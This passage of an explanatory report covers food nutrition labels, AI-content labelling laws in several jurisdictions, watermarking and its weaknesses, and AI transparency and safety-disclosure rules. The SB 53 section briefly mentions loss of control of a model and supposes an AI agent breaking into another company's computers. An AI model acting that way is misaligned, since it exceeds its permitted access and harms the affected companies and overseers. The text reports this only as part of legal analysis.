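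The gap may be narrower for some labels. Song's team found eight real-world studies, in which traffic-light labels increased healthy choices somewhat less than in the full set (1.32 against 1.5). Warnings halved the odds of choosing an unhealthy product in the real-world studies, compared with a cut of about a third overall. These studies are too few to settle the matter, and half took place in settings such as cafés and canteens, but their results are consistent with the evidence from Chile that octagonal warnings change purchases.

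Policy forecasts often start from the laboratory figures. Evans and colleagues estimated that compulsory warnings would cut obesity in England by 4.4 percentage points over twenty years and prevent or delay 110,000 deaths. Their main model assumed that the 12.9% reduction in calories bought reported in Song's review would apply to about half of packaged food and never fade. Their estimate of deaths ranges from 2,000 to 420,000. If the effect fades as it did in the fast-food restaurants, the true figure would be nearer the bottom of that range.

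### The FDA's unfinished front-of-pack label

American companies created their own front-of-pack labels before the government did. In 2009 a group of manufacturers launched Smart Choices, a green tick that appeared on Froot Loops, a cereal about 40% sugar. They suspended it within months, after the FDA raised concerns about misleading labels. In 2011 the industry launched Facts Up Front, which shows calories, saturated fat, sodium and sugar as numbers without saying whether they are high. The FDA agreed not to enforce some of its labelling rules against companies that used it. The Institute of Medicine recommended a single, simple government system the following year, but the FDA did not propose one for more than a decade.

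CSPI and two other groups petitioned the FDA for a compulsory front-of-pack label in August 2022. The FDA tested 41 designs with focus groups, then a shorter list in an online experiment with 9,200 adults. People in the focus groups took a plain "high in" label to mean a product was unhealthy. They found traffic-light colours confusing when a label also covered nutrients to eat more of, such as fibre, because red could mean too much of one thing or too little of another.

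The FDA's *Front-of-Package Nutrition Information* (January 2025) proposed a small black-and-white box showing the saturated fat, sodium and added sugar in a serving. Five cookies might be labelled "High" in saturated fat at 25% of the Daily Value, "Low" in sodium at 5% and "Med" in added sugar at 10%. The agency could include added sugar because it had added this to the main panel in 2016, after refusing in 1993, and now required companies to keep records that inspectors could check. Large companies would have three years to comply after the rule took effect, and small ones four.

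The FDA estimated that the rule would cost $333 million a year over ten years, with reformulation making up 68% of that. It insisted that reformulation was neither a requirement nor a goal, although in the 1990s it had openly named better products as a purpose of the nutrition label.

The proposal was still not final in early December 2026. In June, Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had said he wanted to overhaul front-of-pack labels once the government had defined ultra-processed food, and that the new label might use traffic lights. The definition was then waiting for White House approval (Crawford, 2026, *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition*). The government released a draft at the start of December and described it as a definition for research. Food companies warned that it would confuse shoppers and raise costs (Crawford, 2026, *Trump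 administration proposes UPF definition as industry warns of unintended consequences*).

Susan Mayne, who ran the FDA's food centre until 2023, thinks the agency could have finished the nutrition label first. In *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (2026), she argues that a compulsory "ultra-processed" label would probably face a long First Amendment fight. The draft identifies ultra-processed food by ingredients that signal industrial processing, which makes the label close to a process label. The FDA considers those ingredients safe. By Mayne's reading, a yogurt thickened with pectin, a fibre found in citrus fruit, would count as ultra-processed.

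## Laws requiring labels on AI-generated content, 2018–2026

In September 2018 California passed one of the first laws requiring operators to disclose bots (automated accounts). The Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead a Californian about whether they are dealing with a person, if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. Operators avoid liability if they clearly disclose the bot. The law followed revelations about Russian-run accounts in the 2016 presidential election. A prosecutor has to prove that the operator meant to deceive, and the law does not cover a human who posts a faked video.

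China's rules on "deep synthesis", the legal term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, took effect on 10 January 2023. Companies offering such software had to put a hidden mark in everything it produced, and add a visible label where the output might confuse the public, as with cloned voices and swapped faces. The rules set no common format for the marks, so a social network could not be sure of reading marks made by another company's software.

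### How a file gets its mark

The company behind an image generator can attach metadata to its pictures, which is information stored in the file alongside the image. The main standard for this metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and the public knows its marks as Content Credentials.

The generator writes a record of its own name, the time and the fact that AI made the picture. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the record. It signs the record with a key that only the company holds. A program that opens the file recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the picture or the record since the company signed it.

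The signature makes the record hard to forge, but anyone can delete the record. A screenshot of the flooded street is a new file with no record, and many social networks discard metadata when they shrink a picture for display, leaving a copy that looks like any other unmarked file.

A watermark is part of the content, so it can outlast the metadata. An image generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. The better watermarks are harder to remove than the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggests in *SB 1000* (2026), its analysis of a bill to amend the state's AI labelling law. The analysis describes the technique as being in its infancy and warns that screenshots, file compression and editing programs can strip watermarks relatively easily. Google built its SynthID watermark to survive cropping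 and compression, and a screenshot copies the pixels that carry it. But a determined person can still remove a watermark. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao and colleagues removed watermarks by adding random noise to a picture and having another AI model rebuild it.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark must affect the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each word, a secret rule based on the previous word divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model then chooses green words slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words.

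In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 200 × ½ × ½). A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance in roughly one text in 100 million. If somebody then rewrites half the words, about 70 of the remaining 100 are still green, and so are about 50 of the new ones, for a total of 120. That is only 2.8 standard deviations above average, and a platform that used it as its cut-off would wrongly flag a few thousand of every million human texts. In practice the count would fall further, because changing a word also changes the rule for the next one. Short texts are even harder to detect because they have fewer words to count.

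Marks can also end up on the wrong content. According to the committee's analysis, someone can run a real photograph through a generator that changes nothing but adds an AI watermark, then use the watermark to discredit the photograph. Mislabelling can also happen without any intent to deceive. In 2024 Meta labelled photographs "Made with AI" when people had only retouched them, because editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool in the metadata. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

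When a developer publishes a model's files, people who download them can often delete the code that adds the watermark. No technique prevents this, so lawmakers who want these open models to mark their output have to regulate the sites that distribute the models or the people who run them.

### China's labelling measures

China's second set of rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025, less than six months after the government published them. A compulsory national standard specifies the label format, which the 2023 rules had not done. Text labels on images must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, so a 1,000-pixel square image needs text at least 50 pixels high. Audio can carry a spoken notice or beeps that spell "AI" in Morse code. Files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the company that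 generated the content.

The measures give a duty to each party that handles the file. The company that runs the generator adds both labels. The person who posts the picture must declare that AI made it. The social network checks the metadata and shows one of three notices. If the hidden label is there, the network marks the picture as AI-generated. If the label is missing but the poster has declared that AI made the picture, the network marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the network's software finds signs of AI, it marks the picture as suspected AI-generated content. App stores must also ask developers whether their apps generate AI content, and must check the apps' labelling.

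Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. The generator's operator may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one, provided the operator makes the user responsible for labelling and keeps a record for at least six months.

In February 2026 China's internet regulator reported that it had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The figures show that the state enforces the rules, which is easier for China than for most states because Chinese platforms must know their users' real identities. They do not show how many harmless pictures went unlabelled, because the campaign was aimed mainly at false and harmful material.

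### India and South Korea

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed in October 2025 that a label should cover at least 10% of a picture's area, or the first 10% of an audio clip. Technology companies objected that this was rigid and intrusive. The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, dropped the 10% minimum and require a label that is easy to notice and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata. They cover realistic audio and video, and exempt routine editing such as colour correction. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether an upload is AI-generated and use technical means to check the answers.

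A network that knowingly lets unlabelled AI content through risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, a more serious threat to a large company than most fines. The same rules give networks three hours, down from 36, to remove illegal content after an official order. Both changes give networks a reason to label or delete when in doubt.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that they are using it and to mark the output. Realistic deepfakes need a notice that people can clearly perceive, adapted for works of art so that it doesn't spoil them. Other output can carry a hidden mark instead, if the company tells the user about it. The duty falls on companies that supply AI products and services, not on their users, so an advertiser who makes a commercial with someone else's generator has no labelling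 duty under the Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose none for at least the first year.

### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets transparency rules for AI content. The rules apply whether or not the Act treats an AI system as high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. People who use AI privately are not deployers.

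| Duty | Who has it | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Cases where it is obvious; systems the law authorises for fighting crime |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated audio, images, video and text | Provider | Help with standard editing; output that leaves the user's material substantially unchanged |
| Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Deployer | Lawful systems for fighting crime |
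| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Lighter disclosure for art, satire and fiction; text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for |

All four duties could arise at one hotel chain. The supplier of its booking chatbot must make sure guests know they are talking to a machine. The supplier of its image generator must mark every picture the hotel makes with it. If the hotel publishes a realistic AI picture that misrepresents its terrace, it must disclose that the picture is artificial. If it uses a lobby camera to infer guests' moods, it must tell them.

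The exemption for reviewed text is wide. A newspaper that has an editor check an AI-drafted article and takes responsibility for it does not have to tell readers that AI was used. The duty falls mostly on sites that publish AI text without checking it, and these seem the least likely to comply. The rules also leave a gap for private users. If a teenager makes a deepfake of a classmate at home, the only compulsory label is the generator's hidden mark, which is of little use unless somebody looks for it.

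The EU has gone beyond requiring labels and, since 2 December 2026, has prohibited AI tools for making fake nude images of people or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The duties in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. A law simplifying the EU's AI rules had come into force six days earlier, on 27 July. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but did not delay the other Article 50 duties. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the same law postponed the main rules on high-risk AI by sixteen months or more, so the transparency duties came first. The European Commission published its final guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July, 13 days before they took effect.

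Regulators can fine a company that breaches Article 50 of the EU AI Act up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover if that is more. The rules also apply to American companies whose AI output is used in the EU, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). National authorities enforce most of Article 50, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on general-purpose models, such as the major chatbots, and AI features inside the largest platforms and search engines.

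Article 50 does not require social networks to look for hidden marks or show them to users. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create and lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do so.

### The voluntary code of June 2026

The EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but does not specify a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, provides the details. Six independent experts drafted it over nine months, with more than 187 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments.

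One part, for providers, covers marking and detection. It generally calls for several layers of marking, so that a watermark may survive if the metadata is lost. The other part, for deployers, gives guidance on where to place labels on deepfakes and public-interest texts, and offers an optional EU icon in three versions.

Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no duties to those in the Act. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the law, while one that uses its own method must show that the method works equally well. For signatories, the Commission intends to focus on whether they follow the code.

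About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 had signed by 18 November (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators. The deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania, and several Greek news sites and McCann advertising agencies.

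Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and TikTok were not on the November list, though several of them are major sources of synthetic images, voices or video. Companies not on the list may still mark their output. Adobe, for example, helped to found C2PA, and its Firefly image generator attaches Content Credentials. Article 50 binds these companies as much as the signatories, but they have to justify their methods to a regulator themselves.

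### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law started from the same idea as the EU's, and the two influenced each other as they developed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the *AI Transparency Act* (SB 942) in September 2024, and it was due to apply from 1 January 2026. In October 2025 a second law, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026, the date Article 50 was to take effect. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules called California's Act "instrumental" in their work, in a statement issued by the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Act.

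The 2024 law covered companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users and were open to the public in California. It gave them three main duties for images, video and audio. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it did not cover AI-written text, which Article 50 does.

- **Visible disclosure.** The company had to let users add a clear, lasting notice that AI had made the content. The user could decline.
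- **Latent disclosure.** The company had to put in every file a hidden mark giving its own name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier.
- **A free detection tool.** Anyone had to be able to upload a file or paste a link and learn whether that company's system had made or altered the content.

The visible disclosure rule lasted less than two months. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1000, which removed it with immediate effect. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Becker's main objection was that visible labels encourage people to assume that anything unlabelled is real. Experiments on audiences have since examined this risk. TechNet, an industry group, called such labels "unfeasible". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported most of the bill but opposed the removal, arguing that a visible notice is the quickest way for a person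 to learn where something came from.

The initiative is right about speed, but the option did little against deception, since anyone who meant to deceive others would not have ticked the box. Honest users can still write a caption. More importantly, the change leaves Californians dependent on platforms to make the hidden marks visible, which platforms had no duty to do in 2026.

SB 1000 also widened the law, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The million-user threshold has gone, so a small company with a publicly available image generator is now covered. The exemption for film, television and streaming has gone too, leaving only one for video games that users do not create themselves. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting colour no longer trigger the marking duty, which should prevent some mistakes like Meta's. AI systems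 designed mainly to help disabled people, such as voice generators for those who cannot speak, are exempt until 2029. A disability rights group had warned that labelling such a voice as artificial would misrepresent the speaker and might reveal a disability.

The detection tool is now called a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because it can find only marks that are still there. It detects only marks from the company concerned. A journalist with a suspicious video may have to try several companies' tools. If none finds a mark, the video may be real, may come from a system that doesn't mark its output, or may have lost its mark. Companies can now share a third-party tool, which could reduce the number of places to check.

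The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that broke one rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest developers. Only the state Attorney General and city or county lawyers can sue.

### Platforms, model-sharing sites and cameras

From 1 January 2027, California's law will also cover social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They must detect hidden marks, show users whether a mark identifies content as AI-generated or as coming from a camera, and let users inspect the details. They must not knowingly strip the marks. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives the final wording of the bill that extended this ban to files people download from a platform, so a picture should keep its mark when somebody saves it from one network and posts it on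 another. The Assembly approved the bill by 78 votes to none, and Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 1000.

Platforms have this duty only for marks that follow, or work with, a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA metadata seems likely to qualify, but a private watermark that only its maker can read probably does not, even though it is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot.

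Also from January 2027, websites that let Californians download AI models may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the hidden mark. This rule addresses open models, but it does not stop people from removing the marking code after they download one.

The last rules to take effect cover cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. Manufacturers must embed a hidden mark by default with the maker's name, the model and the time, and let users choose whether to include it. The aim is to mark real photographs as well as artificial ones, so that people need not assume that every unmarked picture is real or that every one is artificial. This will take years to work, because old phones will stay in use.

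In 2025, New York passed a narrower law requiring advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", computer-generated people who do not resemble any real individual. An invented model in a perfume advertisement must be disclosed in New York but may not count as a deepfake in the EU, where a deepfake must resemble something that exists. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1050, in 2026. It would also cover audio-only advertisements, which New York's law excludes (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). As of mid-September, the bill still needed the governor's signature.

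The main general laws differ most in whether a person will see the mark.

| | Visible disclosure | Latent disclosure | AI-written text | Duty on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Required where content may confuse | Required | Covered | Check for marks and show notices |
| India | Required | Required where feasible | Not covered | Large ones must ask users and check |
| South Korea | Required for realistic deepfakes | Accepted for other content | Covered | None specific to labels |
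| European Union | Required from deployers for deepfakes and some text | Required from providers | Covered | None in the AI Act |
| California | No longer required | Required | Not covered | Detect and show marks from January 2027 |

### How much AI content has a label

The best audits date from 2025, before the European and Californian labelling rules took effect, so they show how well platforms labelled content under voluntary commitments. That autumn, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Only about 30% were labelled, and Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own generators, so missing marks from other companies' tools cannot explain all the failures.

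The 30% figure measures only how well platforms recognised a set of test posts. Nobody knows what share of all AI content on those sites has a label, because nobody can reliably count the unmarked items. The figure could be too high for everyday content, since people who want to mislead will often remove marks that a tester leaves in place.

In a smaller test in October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and its notice was in the description, which many people never open. Although the test covered only one video, it shows that platforms can fail to pass the information on even when the generator does what the laws now require. California's 2027 rules address this failure directly, but the AI Act does not.

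Many generators were not marking their output at all. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image systems in light of Article 50 and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 18%. Many of the systems were small services built on a few companies' models, so these percentages are a poor guide to the share of AI images that carried marks. They do suggest that European regulators will have the most difficulty with small services, few of which have signed the code.

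Enforcement outside China has barely begun. In the EU, the marking duty has applied only since 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August, which include most of the popular ones. In California, SB 1000 applies retroactively to the law's first weeks, so a lawsuit filed before 30 September cannot continue if the conduct would be legal under the new version. The state therefore cannot penalize a company for having ignored the visible disclosure requirement in August and September.

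## Rules on publishing information about AI models, 2018–2026

Developers began documenting their models before any law required it. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the "model card", a page or two to be published with a trained model, giving its intended uses, the data used to develop it and its accuracy for different groups of people. In 2022 OpenAI began publishing longer "system cards", which report safety tests on a whole product, including its filters, and other large developers followed.

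Over time the companies wrote more about risks and less about how they had built their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a detailed system card but declined to disclose the training data or the amount of computing power used, citing competition and safety.

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much AI companies disclose with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large model that other products build on.) Companies get one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, such as disclosing their main data sources or the energy used in training. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

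Changes in measurement explain some of this movement. In 2024 companies submitted reports to the Index for the first time, and on average they disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. In 2025 the team rewrote many of the indicators, added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and had to gather the information itself for six of the thirteen companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

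IBM scored 95 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which probably ask more questions than the public does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. There is little evidence that customers treat a company's silence as a bad sign, as unravelling requires.

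Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. None adequately reported how much its models' training data overlapped with the questions used to test them, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. Wan and colleagues don't expect the market to fix many of these omissions.

### Training data in California

California's AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services", according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Developers had to post summaries on their websites by 1 January 2026 for systems released since the start of 2022. They must now post one before each new release or substantial update.

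California's training data disclosure duty applies to both free and paid systems, with no exemption for small companies. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune somebody else's model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft, or for national defence are exempt.

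*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that the summary must cover. They include who supplied or owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, when they collected the data, and whether they used synthetic data (data that an AI model generated).

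The original bill would have required more disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Shen and colleagues, traces it through the legislature. Opponents argued that its terms were vague and that it would expose trade secrets. Lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges in place of exact numbers, and narrowed the bill to generative AI. The law still faces a court challenge from xAI.

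### Training data and documentation in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission published the form they must fill in nine days before the duty began, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Companies must post the summary on their own website and wherever they publicly distribute the model, no later than the model's release, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

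The EU form makes summaries easier to compare than California's free-form statements. It has boxes for the names of large public datasets and web crawlers (programs that copy websites), and for the most relevant websites crawled. The notice defines the most relevant websites as the top 10% by volume. This requirement caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

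Companies report the amount of training data only in bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Two models in the middle band could differ 10,000-fold in the amount of text used. Open Future, a campaign group whose own proposal influenced the form, wanted precise figures and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the EU watered down much of the detail.

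Most of the information the AI Act requires about these models does not reach the public. Developers must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. They must also tell companies that build on a model what the model can and cannot do, much as a chemical supplier gives an employer a safety data sheet. Developers of the most powerful models must assess the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

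### Safety frameworks in California and New York

In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm, and asked a group of experts for advice. The experts argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that information about developers' safety practices would help lawmakers decide whether further rules were needed. Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law, in September 2025. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill.

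SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how they would reduce the risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessment and outside testers' role in it.

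The law lets the state penalise a company that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not set a required level of safety. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise little.

Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. These incidents include losing control of a model when this causes death or injury. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anybody does not clearly qualify. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without the companies' names. Until then, outsiders cannot see how many incidents have been reported.

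New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require faster incident reports than SB 53 does and set up a new office to oversee developers.

| Law | What developers disclose | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
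| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Public | Before release, since January 2026 | None of its own; $2,500 per violation under another law |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Public | By release, since August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | Authorities on request; companies building on the model | Since August 2025 | The same |
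| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Public | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State emergency office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The same |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Public | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | State | Within 72 hours | The same |

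### What readers can learn from the summaries

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems on one short page. It lists four broad sources: public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the data may be copyrighted or personal. The summary gives the size as "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset.

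OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the EU form, is seven pages long and more informative. The model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video, which are the highest size ranges on the form. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It also names its crawler, GPTBot, and says it used GPT-5.6 and other earlier models to generate synthetic data. In the box for the most relevant websites, OpenAI lists only types of site, such as research repositories and "region-specific portals".

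A website owner can learn which crawler to block, and a ChatGPT user can learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations unless they opt out, but a novelist or newspaper editor cannot find out whether OpenAI used their work. OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No" on the question about commercial licences from rightsholders, explaining that it has broad partnerships that may include access to private archives.

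The two documents also differ on dates. In California, OpenAI wrote that it began collecting data in about 2018. On the EU form, it gave the period for crawled data as about March 2013 to May 2026, which begins before the company existed. The oldest pages may have come from someone else's crawl, but OpenAI does not explain this. The Californian page also gives 2021 as the year OpenAI first used its datasets, although the company released GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI does not explain this either, but perhaps the page refers only to the systems that AB 2013 covers.

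Google's Californian statement is also brief and covers products from Search to YouTube. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three and addresses every required topic, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of them is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many smaller developers to model their summaries on these early ones, which would make a one-page statement an accepted standard.

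### Disclosures that don't match their purpose

Shen and colleagues argue that data disclosure laws fail in three ways, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies publish.

An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings isn't helped by a statement that the data "may be protected by copyright", because that would be true of nearly every large model. She needs a way to submit a drawing and get a yes or no answer, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. No law they examined provides it. A researcher who wants to know whether the data represent the whole population needs a random sample of the data, or all of it. Even the full data would not show whether the model is fair, because a developer can correct for unbalanced data by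 giving rare examples more weight in training.

California lawmakers have considered a bill, AB 412, that would go further and require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the necessary information often does not exist. This is a strong objection to requiring a complete list, because copyright arises automatically and no register covers every work, but a weaker one to letting owners ask about a particular work, because the developer only has to search for the work the owner supplies. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright counsel urged lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

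### Why training data is harder to check than fat

A chemist can check the fat content on a nutrition label by buying the packet and measuring the fat. An outsider who can only use an AI model has to infer what data it was trained on, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts that data well, and the finished product is the set of numbers.

The usual test for whether a model was trained on a text is whether it predicts passages from that text suspiciously well. This can miss real cases, because a model may have learned from a book without reproducing it. It can also produce false alarms, because other websites may quote the book, and models sometimes complete, word for word, passages that were never in their training data.

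Suppose a test flags 30% of the books a model trained on and 5% of those it didn't. If a regulator tests 1,000 books, of which the developer used 100, the test will flag 30 books correctly and 45 wrongly, so most of the flagged books will be ones the developer didn't use.

Omissions are the hardest to catch. An investigator can confirm that a developer used Common Crawl by looking for traces of it, but confirming that the developer used nothing else requires guessing what else to look for. Other facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or how much the company paid the workers who labelled it.

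Inspectors could check much more with access to the company's records. The FDA eventually took this approach for added sugar. A US court has let authors suing OpenAI inspect its training data. But inspectors who search for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations.

Researchers are also working on methods that need less access. A publisher could plant a unique nonsense phrase in its web pages and later test whether a model recognises it. A developer could publish a hash of its dataset before training, then prove mathematically that it had trained on nothing else. Such proofs are still too slow and unreliable for large models.

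The enforcement gap that Shen and colleagues describe involves staff and incentives as well as technology. The FDA has many scientists but stopped checking random samples of nutrition labels, and the agencies that would have to check AI disclosures have few AI experts. AB 2013 does not name an enforcer, but California's Attorney General can probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state Justice Department has asked for money to do so. Private plaintiffs could not collect those penalties. They would also have to show that they lost money because a company failed to disclose, which is harder than showing that it used their work.

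A company that names a pirated library in its training-data summary gives authors evidence for a copyright lawsuit, which could cost far more than a penalty for vagueness. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books.

### Who might use the information

The impact gap occurs when a disclosure is accurate but does not change what companies do. Shen and colleagues give three reasons to expect it. Ordinary users will not understand a full account of how a company gathered and processed its data. Those who do may find no better alternative, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also satisfy a disclosure rule with phrases such as "publicly available online content" without changing their practices.

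This prediction dates from January 2026, days after AB 2013 took effect, so it isn't based on data about the law's effects. The strongest argument is that AI users have fewer alternatives. Shoppers could choose a leaner salad dressing, but someone who objects to training on copyrighted text has few capable models to choose from.

Summaries may still be useful to journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators, and Shen and colleagues recommend designing the rules for these readers. Some already use the EU forms. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades them in *GPAI Training Transparency*, and Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* turns them into a dataset for comparing companies. Such comparisons are possible because companies fill in a form for each model instead of publishing a single page for all their systems.

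Experts can't make up for facts that developers leave out. Common Crawl publishes a new version regularly, and a researcher who knew which versions a developer used could look up exactly which web pages they contained. Most companies that name Common Crawl don't give the version. Adding it would take very little work, though it might help authors to sue.

Safety disclosures are better suited to experts than to the public. Few people will study a developer's plan for handling a model that could help make a biological weapon. But a regulator or a rival laboratory can compare the plan with the test results for the next model, and California can act under SB 53 if the two don't match.

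### Compliance and enforcement so far

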